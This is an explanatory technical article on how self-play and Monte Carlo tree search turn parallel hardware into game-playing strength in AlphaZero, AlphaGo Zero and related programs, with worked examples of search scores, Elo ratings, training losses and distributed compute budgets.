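# How self-play and search convert parallel computation into game-playing capability

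## Games, networks, ratings and parallel hardware

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against itself. It plays a game, adjusts its neural network based on the result, and plays again, often millions of times. In search, an older technique, the program looks ahead through possible continuations before it moves and uses what it finds to improve on its first choice. DeepMind's AlphaZero combined the two. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level, with no human games to learn from.

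Self-play takes a great deal of computation, but the games are independent of each other, so thousands of machines can play at once with little communication between them. Self-play therefore converts parallel hardware into playing strength unusually directly, although some parts of the method must still run in sequence.

### Games and their trees

Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. Zero-sum means that one player's win is the other's loss, so if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' results always add up to zero. Perfect information means that both players know everything relevant about the position. Poker is not a perfect-information game because players hide their cards. Backgammon has dice but hides nothing, so people sometimes count it as a perfect-information game (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026).

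In a perfect-information game without dice, every position has a definite outcome under perfect play, which can be found mechanically using a game tree. The tree starts at the current position and has a branch for each legal move. Each resulting position has a branch for each legal reply, and so on until every line reaches the end of a game. The outcome is then found by working backwards from the ends, choosing the best branch for the player to move at each position.

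The game trees of chess and Go are too large to search exhaustively. With *b* legal moves per position and *d* moves per game, a tree holds about *b^d* sequences of moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess, or roughly 10^123 sequences, and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go, or roughly 10^360.

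Searching positions instead of move sequences would save work, because many sequences lead to the same position, but chess and Go still have too many positions for any stock of hardware to search exhaustively. Plaat estimates 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. Stockfish, the conventional chess program that AlphaZero played against, searched about 70 million positions per second. At that rate, 10^47 positions would take more than 10^31 years, and a million copies of Stockfish dividing the work perfectly would still need more than 10^25. Checkers has only about 10^18 positions, and researchers have solved it, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess and Go programs instead have to examine a tiny part of the tree and judge well.

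### Policy and value

There are two obvious places to cut. A program can stop a line early and put an estimate of the outcome in place of everything below it, which makes the tree shallower. It can also concentrate on the moves that look plausible, which makes the tree narrower. AlphaZero's network has one output for each job. Write *s* for the position and θ for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Then

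(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*).

The policy **p** gives a probability for each legal move, before any search. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 slots for moves, enough to cover every way of moving a piece from every square. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value *v*, between −1 and +1, is the network's estimate of how the game will end for the player to move. If we count a draw as half a point, a value of 0.28 corresponds to an expected score of (1 + 0.28)/2, or 64%.

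Computing **p** and *v* from a position takes one forward pass through the network. The program encodes the board as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using fixed weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the results to the next layer. Better networks tend to need more computation per pass. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, a 13-layer policy network predicted 57% of human experts' moves and took 3 milliseconds to choose a move. A much simpler policy predicted 24% but took only 2 microseconds.

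To make a gradient update, the program takes a batch of positions for which it now has better answers, runs forward passes on them, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. For the value *v*, the better answer is the result *z* of the finished game, and the loss is (*z* − *v*)². If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, *z* is −1 and the loss is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The update lowers the value for that position and, since all positions share the same weights, for similar positions.

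### Learning from one's own games

It is not obvious that a program can get anywhere by playing itself. A network with random weights plays random moves, and the games it learns from are terrible. The early evidence that this need not be fatal came from backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a small network that scored the position after every legal move and played the highest-scoring one, for both sides. After each move, his program changed the weights *w* by

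Δ*w* = α (*Y*_{t+1} − *Y*_t) Σ_{k=1..t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w *Y*_k.

Here *Y*_t is the network's estimate of the outcome at step *t*, α is a small step size, and ∇_w *Y*_k is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at step *k*. The rule moves earlier estimates towards the later one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game the real result replaces *Y*_{t+1}, which is how information about winning and losing enters the training.

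The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, the best network that started with no knowledge of good play roughly equalled Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed input features, the new program surpassed every previous backgammon program. TD-Gammon 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. That is a small sample for a game with dice, but Robertie judged that the program played within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. The later versions also looked a move further ahead, so the gain did not come from self-play alone.

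TD-Gammon's heavy use of computation before play and its exposure to dice both matter for chess and Go. Other programs of the day used their computation for deep search during the game, while TD-Gammon did most of its own beforehand. Computation done before the player is used is now called training compute, and computation used to choose moves in an actual game is called play-time compute. The dice forced the network into a wide variety of positions. Tesauro warned that without them a program might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a horrible strategy that happens to hold up against itself. He expected games like chess and Go to need an outside source of randomness, and AlphaZero does add random noise to its move choices during training.

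Go took another two decades. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. It trained first on 30 million positions from games on a Go server, then through self-play. In October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a successor that started from random play and used one network for policy and value where AlphaGo had used two. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In December 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games.

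All of these programs search, but self-play can work without it. Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program, QZero, for five months on seven graphics processors with no search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* reports that QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. Developers can therefore choose to put more computation into self-play or into search.

### What parallel hardware is good at

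Neural networks usually run on accelerators, which are either graphics processors (GPUs) or purpose-built chips such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Evaluating a single board position often leaves many of them idle. The chip must also fetch the network's weights from memory and start each calculation, and this overhead is about the same for one position as for several hundred. Evaluating positions in large batches uses more of the units and spreads the overhead across many positions.

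Evaluating positions in batches increases throughput, the number of results per second, but also increases latency, the wait for any one result. In an invented example, a chip takes 1 millisecond to evaluate one position and 4 milliseconds to evaluate 256 together. It evaluates 1,000 positions per second one at a time and 64,000 per second in batches, but each batched result takes four times as long to arrive.

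In its chess training, AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds per move, so a game of 80 moves lasted a little over 3 seconds. Playing 44 million such games one after another would have taken about four and a half years. By running several thousand games at once on 5,000 TPUs, AlphaZero played all 44 million in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 per second, without making any individual game faster.

Whether more machines help therefore depends on whether the work can run in parallel. Separate games can run at the same time, as can the positions within a batch. The moves of one game must be chosen in order, because the program needs to know the position after move 40 before it can choose move 41. The layers of a network must also be computed in order, since each takes its input from the one before. Gradient updates are sequential too, because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced.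 AlphaZero's chess run made 700,000 updates in nine hours, or one every 46 milliseconds. Extra machines can shorten an update by sharing its batch, but they cannot start an update before the last one ends. Search falls between these cases. It uses what it has already found to decide where to look next, yet AlphaGo ran a single search across many machines.

### Measuring strength

Playing strength needs a unit, and the usual one is the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

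expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

| Rating difference *d* | 10^(−*d*/400) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.100 | 91% |

Only differences matter, so a rating means nothing until someone fixes a reference player. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten, which takes the expected score from 91% to 99% at a difference of 800. For a sense of scale in human terms, Silver and colleagues equate 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning, with roughly one amateur dan rank in Go. (The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10. Read literally, that would turn a 400-point lead into a 73% score, and it is most likely a slip of notation.)

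The formula can also be used to calculate rating differences from match results. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64 points out of 100, a difference of 100 Elo. In 100 games of shogi against the champion program Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, which is 91 points and a difference of about 400 Elo. The chess difference is only a quarter as large, even though AlphaZero lost no chess games. As Silver and colleagues point out, frequent draws between strong players compress the rating scale in chess. The same Elo difference therefore does not represent the same achievement in different games.

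### One stock of machines, four uses

Suppose someone has a fixed number of accelerators for a month and wants the strongest possible player. They can generate more self-play games, search deeper before each move, run a larger network, or update the network more often.

Self-play games, search simulations and larger networks compete for the same hardware. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, where a simulation is one descent of the search tree that usually ends with the network evaluating a new position. At 80 moves per game, that is up to 64,000 forward passes for one game of chess. Doubling the simulations per move roughly halves the number of games the same machines can play. A network that takes twice as long per pass has the same effect, unless its better predictions allow a shallower search.

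More frequent updates need fresh positions to learn from. When AlphaGo's developers trained its value network on complete human games, the network memorised the outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so a game provides much less information than its length suggests. The developers then generated 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the training and test errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The extra games required more computation, but machines could play them in parallel.

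## How search finds a better move than the network alone

AlphaZero uses the result of a finished game as the target for its network's value, but it needs another target for the policy because the result doesn't show which moves were good. It gets this target from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses several hundred forward passes to search from the current position and produces a new set of move probabilities. AlphaZero chooses its move from these probabilities and later trains the network to predict them.

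The difference between the two sets of probabilities can be very large. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament of Go programs both with and without search. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055 Elo. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though nobody could check that figure directly.

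### One simulation

The search grows a tree with the current position at its root. Each simulation walks down the tree, usually adds one new position, and updates the records along its path. For every move *a* from a position in the tree, the program stores:

- *P*(*a*), the network's policy for the move, also called its prior;
- *n*(*a*), the number of simulations that have taken the move;
- *Q*(*a*), the average evaluation returned by those simulations, from −1 to +1, for the player making the move.

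The first step is selection. At each position, the program takes the move with the largest score

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)),

where *N* is the sum of *n* over all moves from that position and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network rates highly and for moves with few simulations.

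Here is an invented example with three moves, 15 simulations so far and *c* = 1.5.

| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Because the network gives the first move twice the probability of the second, the early simulations try the first move. Their results are poor, so the next simulation tries the second move.

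Selection continues down the tree, with each player's moves scored from that player's side, until the path leaves the tree. In the expansion step, the program adds the new position, called a leaf. In the evaluation step, the network computes the leaf's policy and value in one forward pass. The policy supplies *P* for the moves later simulations may take from the leaf. If the game is over at the end of the path, the program uses the result under the rules instead of running the network. Before AlphaGo Zero, Go programs evaluated leaves partly or wholly by playing fast, partly random games to the end, hence the "Monte Carlo" in the name.

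In the last step, backup, the program passes the evaluation back up the path, reversing its sign whenever the player changes, and updates *n* and *Q* for each move along the way. Suppose the simulation takes the second move, then a reply by the opponent, and the network gives the resulting leaf a value of −0.2 for the player at the root. The second move's four earlier evaluations averaged 0.3, for a sum of 1.2. Adding −0.2 makes the sum 1.0 over five simulations, so *Q* falls to 0.2. With *N* now 16, the three scores are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.30, so the next simulation takes the second move again. When several simulations run at once, a temporary penalty called virtual loss steers them towards different leaves.

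The bonus shrinks as a move collects simulations and grows slowly when simulations go elsewhere. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, show the effect with two slot machines that pay +1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and −1 otherwise. The policy initially gives them equal probability. The selection rule keeps sampling the worse machine indefinitely, but that machine's share of simulations falls roughly as 1/√*N*.

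The same concentration happens at every level of the tree, so *Q* is more than an average over arbitrary continuations. In another of Frankston and Howard's examples, a single player can go left and receive 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and 2. If the player chose evenly at the second step, going right would be worth −0.5, and left would look better. Frankston and Howard's proposed version of the search favours the better second choice, and after 1,003 simulations it values going right at about 1.98 and assigns that move a probability of 98.4%.

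Averaging also helps when the network makes mistakes. Conventional chess programs such as Stockfish use alpha-beta search, which passes the single best line's evaluation up to the root, so one badly overrated leaf can decide the move. Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's averaging over a large subtree lets such errors cancel. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) caution that a neural network's evaluations may be biased and correlated. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, more simulations of that type repeat the mistake.

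### From simulation counts to a training target

After the last simulation, the program turns the counts at the root into probabilities:

π(*a*) = *n*(*a*)^(1/τ) / Σ_b *n*(*b*)^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the move with the most simulations. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the simulations. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the move with the most simulations. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, so that its games varied, and nearly 0 after that.

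Visit counts are a more reliable guide than *Q*, because a single overly high evaluation can give a move a high average, but the move will receive hundreds of simulations only if its average stays high.

Suppose later simulations bring the second move's *Q* back to 0.3 and leave the other averages unchanged. After 800 simulations, the selection rule will have given the three moves about 60, 728 and 12 visits. At τ = 1, the search target is therefore (0.075, 0.91, 0.015), compared with the network's policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

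For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the position, the search target **π** and, once the game ends, the result *z*. It then trains the network to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ_a π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + κ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is the cross-entropy between the search target and the policy, which is smallest when the two are equal. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.17 for the network's current policy and would fall to 0.34 if the policy matched the target. The third term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its training data. Its constant, κ, was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

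The policy learns from the search at each position, while the value learns from the final result of the game. Because search chose the moves in that game, the value estimates how the position turns out when both sides play with search. This is more useful than an estimate of how it turns out when both sides play from the network alone.

### Why repeating the step compounds

Once training has moved the policy towards the search target, the network can produce in one forward pass roughly what previously took 800 simulations. The next search starts from this improved policy. In the example, the policy already favours the second move over the first, so the search can use most of its simulations on what happens after the second move. The same network also supplies the policy and value everywhere else in the tree, so the search becomes more accurate at depth too. The search therefore produces better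 targets, which are used to train the network again.

Anthony, Tian and Barber described a loop of this kind in their 2017 paper *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is the apprentice, but the search relies on the network and improves along with it. Silver and colleagues credit expert iteration with improving on the state of the art in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides.

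The improvement comes from feeding the trained network back into the search. An earlier Atari system by Guo and colleagues also trained a network on the output of MCTS, but its search never used that network, as Silver and colleagues point out. The training targets therefore never improved.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing does (policy evaluation) and using those estimates to find a better one (policy improvement). In AlphaGo Zero, the results of games played with search provide the evaluation, and the search target provides the improvement. The network is then trained on both, but it fits them only approximately, and some of the improvement can be lost if the network is too small or has seen too few examples.

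At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its policy and value estimates are uninformative. The only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine the result when a game ends. The value estimates will probably become accurate first for positions a few moves from the end, and then for earlier ones, as searches begin to reach positions that the network already evaluates accurately.

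After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, using 1,600 simulations per move, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-play network, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Training on search targets apparently worked better than training on human moves. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the targets, because the two networks also learned position values from different games.

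### Why the target should be better than the policy

The argument so far assumes that search improves on the policy. AlphaZero's selection rule was designed by hand, and for some time there was no precise account of what its simulation counts converge to. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, supplied one. They consider the probabilities **y** that maximise

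Σ_a *y*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ KL(**P**, **y**), with λ = *c*√*N* / (*A* + *N*),

where *A* is the number of available moves. The first part is the average *Q* of a player that moves according to **y**. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The formula therefore rewards high *Q* and penalises departures from the network's policy. The penalty's weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, so the policy dominates early in a search and the evaluations dominate later.

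The best **y** is *y*(*a*) = λ*P*(*a*)/(*u* − *Q*(*a*)), where the constant *u* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard explain it as the division of simulations at which every move has the same selection score. The search gives each new simulation to the move with the highest score, which lowers that move's score. For the three moves in the example, with *Q* fixed at −0.1, 0.3 and 0.0, the optimum changes with the number of simulations as follows.

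| Simulations | λ | First move | Second move | Third move | Average *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The average *Q* of the optimum is never lower than that of the network's policy. The policy is itself a candidate for **y** and has zero penalty, so any other candidate that scores higher than the policy after its penalty is subtracted must have a higher average *Q*.

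This describes the ideal division of simulations, which the actual counts only approximate. Grill and colleagues prove that the selection rule always picks a move whose share of the simulations, counting one extra simulation per move, is no higher than its share in the optimum. If the optimum doesn't change during the search, each move's final share is within (*A* − 1)/(*A* + *N*) of its optimal share. For three moves and 800 simulations, that is a quarter of a percentage point. For the 362 possible moves in Go, it is 31 percentage points, a very weak guarantee. The bound is tight only when the simulations far outnumber the moves.

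Grill and colleagues give three reasons why counts make poor targets when simulations are few. A search that finds a very good leaf late may end before the counts reflect it. Counts are also coarse, since two simulations can only produce shares of 0, ½ and 1. And moves that the search never tries get a share of zero, however good they are. They therefore computed the optimum directly and used it instead of the counts. They report that this version outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, most clearly when simulations were few.

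All these arguments are about the search's estimates of *Q*. Oren and colleagues note that a higher average of approximate values does not by itself guarantee better play.

### Learning from two simulations

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez et al., 2022) gives a small example in which search makes the policy worse. Three moves have true values 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player following the policy scores 0.2 on average. If a search has two simulations and spends them on the two most probable moves, it finds that both are worth 0, and the player chooses one of them and scores 0. AlphaZero's selection rule, without added noise, tries the same two moves. The training target from the search is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), which pushes the probability of the only good move towards zero.

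Their remedy is to choose which moves to search at random, in a way that keeps the policy's preferences. For each move, the program draws a random number *g*(*a*) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to log *P*(*a*). This distribution has a convenient property: the move with the largest sum is an exact random sample from the policy. The moves with the *k* largest sums are a sample of *k* different moves. The program searches those moves and plays the one with the largest

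*g*(*a*) + log *P*(*a*) + σ(*Q*(*a*)),

where σ is any function that increases with *Q*.

Without search, the program would play the move with the largest *g* + log *P*, and its average result would match the policy's. The search always includes that move. If another move overtakes it when σ(*Q*) is added, that other move must have a higher *Q*, because it started behind. So if the action values *Q* are exact, the move chosen by search is never worse than the one the program would have played without it, whatever the random numbers were. In the three-move example, two samples include the good move 49% of the time, so the average score can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49.

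Danihelka and colleagues also replace the simulation counts with a training target that adds σ(*Q*) to log *P* for each move and converts the results into probabilities. For a move the search has not tried, the target uses the policy's average value in place of *Q*, so the move is neither favored nor penalized for being untried. In the example, the good move's target probability would no longer drop to zero just because the search missed it.

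With more simulations, the program uses sequential halving at the root. It might start with 16 sampled moves and 200 simulations, divided into four rounds of 50. Each round splits its simulations evenly among the remaining moves and then drops the worse half. The last two moves get about 25 simulations each in the final round. The aim is to find one good move to play, so it doesn't matter if other moves tried during the search turn out badly.

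Danihelka and colleagues tested the method on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. All the players used 800 simulations per move in the games that measured their strength, so the result doesn't show how well Gumbel MuZero plays with only two. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with four or fewer simulations, and the Gumbel version again learned with two.

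With 400 simulations, the advantage mostly disappeared. In full-size Go, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero, and Gumbel AlphaZero matched AlphaZero in chess. AlphaZero's rule therefore seems to work well with many simulations, even though it lacks the guarantee.

### When search fails to improve the policy

Too few simulations can leave the search target almost identical to the policy. If all moves have the same *Q*, the selection rule divides simulations roughly in proportion to *P*, and only differences in *Q* change that division. Wu (2020), who introduced the Go program KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observes that the policy "does not readily improve" with small searches for this reason. The best number of simulations in training depends on what else the available computation is needed for.

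Even a large search may never try a good move if its prior is tiny. In AlphaZero an untried move starts with *Q* = 0, so its score is *c* *P* √*N*. Suppose the leading move has an average of 0.3 and *c* is again 1.5. The search cannot select the untried move until 1.5 *P* √*N* exceeds 0.3, which means *N* must exceed 0.04/*P*². That is 400 simulations for a prior of 0.01 and 40,000 for a prior of 0.001. AlphaZero's training searches used only 800, so the move with the 0.001 prior would get a search target of zero. Training would then lower its prior further, making the next search even less likely to try it.

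Root noise is AlphaZero's defence against this. During self-play, the program replaces the priors at the root with

*P*′(*a*) = 0.75 *P*(*a*) + 0.25 η(*a*),

where η is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter α controls how evenly they are spread, and with a small α most of the probability falls on a few moves. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. If the move with a prior of 0.001 happens to draw η = 0.4, its prior rises to about 0.1, and the search will probably try it within about 20 simulations. Most moves get almost nothing from any one draw, but over millions of games nearly every kind of move gets a turn.

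Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, and the simulations that explore them count toward the search target, so the network learns to give these moves some probability. Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise can even make a perfect policy worse. The noise also applies only at the root, so the search can miss an opponent's strong reply two moves deeper until the game reaches that position and noise can promote the reply.

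The search can stop exploring a good move after trying it if the network undervalues the resulting position. For example, if the network evaluates the position after a sound sacrifice as −0.6, the move's *Q* becomes −0.6 after one simulation, and the search may not return to it before the simulations run out. In informal tests with KataGo, Wu noticed that good moves promoted by noise remained undiscovered because their first evaluation was bad.

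Wu's solution was to give each root move at least √(2*P*′*N*) simulations once it had been tried. With *P*′ = 0.1 and *N* = 600, that is about 11, which can be enough for the search to look past the first evaluation. Before training, KataGo subtracts the forced simulations from the counts, unless the search found the move good enough to justify them. This lets the search explore widely without training the network to play the bad moves it explored.

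Extra simulations cannot correct a value estimate that is wrong throughout the subtree. Only the results of finished games that reach such positions can correct it. If the wrong estimate makes the search avoid these positions for both players, self-play produces few of the games needed to correct it.

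## Running self-play on many machines

Machines that play separate games must still receive new networks and send their games to the training process. AlphaGo Zero divided this work among processes that ran at the same time and exchanged little data.

### Actors, replay buffer and learner

An actor is a process that generates self-play games. It loads a recent copy of the network, uses search to choose both sides' moves, and sends a record of each finished game to the replay buffer, a store of recent games. The learner draws batches of positions from the buffer and uses them to update the network. The learner periodically publishes the new weights, and the actors load them.

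AlphaGo Zero's buffer held the latest 500,000 games, or about 100 million positions if a game lasts 200 moves. The learner drew each batch of 2,048 positions at random from the whole buffer, so few positions in a batch came from the same game and shared its result. The learner could also rotate and reflect each Go position to get eight examples from one, without any more self-play. AlphaZero didn't do this, because the rules of chess and shogi aren't symmetric.

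AlphaGo Zero had an evaluator between the learner and the actors. After every 1,000 updates, the evaluator played 400 games between the new network and the best one so far, and the actors switched only if the new network won more than 55%. Over 400 evenly matched games, the share of wins has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so an equally strong network would pass about one time in 40. A network that was 35 Elo stronger would pass about half the time, so the test rejects many slightly better networks as well as bad ones.

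AlphaZero has no evaluator to test new networks, so its actors always use the latest weights. KataGo has a lenient one. A new network has to win only 100 of 200 test games against the current network, so the test mainly stops networks that have become clearly worse.

Networks sometimes become worse during training. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, which also had no evaluator. The strength of its networks varied widely during training, and one of the paper's rating methods shows a decline between the 300,000th and the 400,000th update. Without an evaluator, the actors generate games with the weaker networks too.

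The actors do not need to communicate with each other. Both players in a game use the same network in the same process, so each game depends only on the weights, the rules and the actor's random numbers. Those random numbers must differ between actors, or machines with the same weights would play the same games. If an actor crashes, the system loses only that actor's unfinished games. A new machine can join mid-run once it has the current weights.

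Actors can save computation by resigning lost games, but this can corrupt the training data. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. The buffer then recorded White wins that agreed with the network's mistake, which lowered the network's value error without making its estimates more accurate. AlphaGo Zero disabled resignation in 10% of its games and used them to set a resignation threshold at which fewer than 5% of resigned games were winnable.

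### What crosses the network

The actors get their weights from the learner. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 38 layers with about 590,000 weights each, and roughly 23 million weights in total. At four bytes per weight, a copy takes about 90 megabytes. The learner saved 700 checkpoints in three days, or one every six minutes. An actor that downloaded every checkpoint would have received a quarter of a megabyte per second on average. The real figure was lower because the evaluator rejected some checkpoints.

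Actors send game records back to the learner. Tian and colleagues describe a record that contains the result, the moves and the search target for each move. It doesn't need the board positions, because the learner can recreate them by replaying the moves. A search target in Go consists of 362 simulation counts. At two bytes per count, the targets for a 200-move game take about 145 kilobytes, and compression would shrink this a lot because most counts are zero. At 1,600 forward passes per move, the game takes 320,000 forward passes to produce, so the actor sends less than half a byte per forward pass.

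AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. At that rate, all its actors together would have sent about 2.7 megabytes per second, which an ordinary office connection can carry. Distributing the weights requires moving much more data. Sending 90 megabytes to 5,000 actors adds up to 450 gigabytes for each update, so a large system needs intermediate servers that pass copies on. Actors can keep playing with their old weights until the new ones arrive.

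Some variants also send the actors positions to start from. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, store positions that the program misjudged and start some self-play games from them instead of from the opening position. They measure how badly the program misjudged a position by the squared difference between the search's value and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, the method gained an average of 77 Elo over AlphaZero. It adds only one position per game to the traffic, and the actors still don't need to contact each other.

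### How an actor fills its batches

An accelerator is efficient only when it evaluates many positions at once, but a search normally needs the result of one simulation before it can choose the next. An actor can still fill a batch by playing many games at the same time. In each game, the search walks down its tree to a leaf and queues that position, and the actor moves to the next game without waiting for the result. Once every game has contributed a leaf, the accelerator evaluates the whole queue in one batch. Each game then backs up its own result and begins its next simulation. When a game ends, the actor starts another in its place to keep the batches full.

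A hypothetical chip takes 1 millisecond to evaluate one position and 4 milliseconds to evaluate 256 together. With 800 simulations per move and 80 moves per game, an actor playing one chess game at a time would finish each in 64 seconds, or about 56 games per hour. If it played 256 games at once, each would take 256 seconds, but the actor would complete 3,600 per hour.

This calculation ignores the time the ordinary processor spends walking the trees. An actor can hide most of that time by keeping two groups of games, with the processor working on one while the accelerator evaluates the other. The actor also needs memory for every tree. If a Go search stores 16 bytes for each of 362 moves at 1,600 positions, one tree takes 9 megabytes and 256 trees take 2.4 gigabytes.

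Tian and colleagues ran several self-play workers on each GPU to increase throughput. Each game then took longer, so they made self-play asynchronous. An actor can also batch several leaves from the same search, as AlphaGo Zero did with eight at a time, but some simulations must then start before the results of earlier ones are available.

AlphaZero's published totals don't show how many games each TPU played at once. If each TPU ran one search at a time, taking 40 milliseconds per move, 5,000 TPUs would have made about 4 billion chess moves in nine hours. Over 44 million games, that is 92 moves per game, a plausible length. But if each TPU had interleaved 100 games, taking 4 seconds per move in each, the TPUs would have produced the same number of games.

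### The published runs

The table compares four Go runs. A block is a group of two main layers in the network. The last row gives the ratio of computation used for play to computation used for learning.

| | AlphaGo Zero, first run | AlphaGo Zero, second run | AlphaZero, 2017 | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks | 20 blocks | 20 blocks |
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 21 million | 20 million |
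| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Positions per batch | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Updates | 700,000 | 3.1 million | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| Duration | 3 days | 40 days | 34 hours | 16 days |
| Hardware for play | unpublished | unpublished | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
| Hardware for learning | 64 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 64 second-generation TPUs | 8 GPUs |
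| Play : learning, at 200 moves per game | 365 | 490 | 390 | 690 |

For AlphaGo Zero's first run, the calculation is:

play: 4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.57 × 10^12 forward passes

learning: 700,000 updates × 2,048 examples × 3 ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 forward passes.

The factor of 3 is a standard approximation. Learning from an example takes a forward pass to find the error and then a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation because it calculates how the error depends on both the inputs and the weights of each layer. Play therefore took about 365 times as much computation as learning.

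Silver and colleagues published the numbers of games, simulations and updates, but the figure of 200 moves per game is an assumption. Tsai and colleagues note that games on the full-size board often exceed 250 moves. At 250 moves, the ratio would rise to about 460. If each of AlphaZero's Go searches had a TPU to itself, its totals work out to only about 146 moves per game, and AlphaGo Zero's ratio at that length would be about 270.

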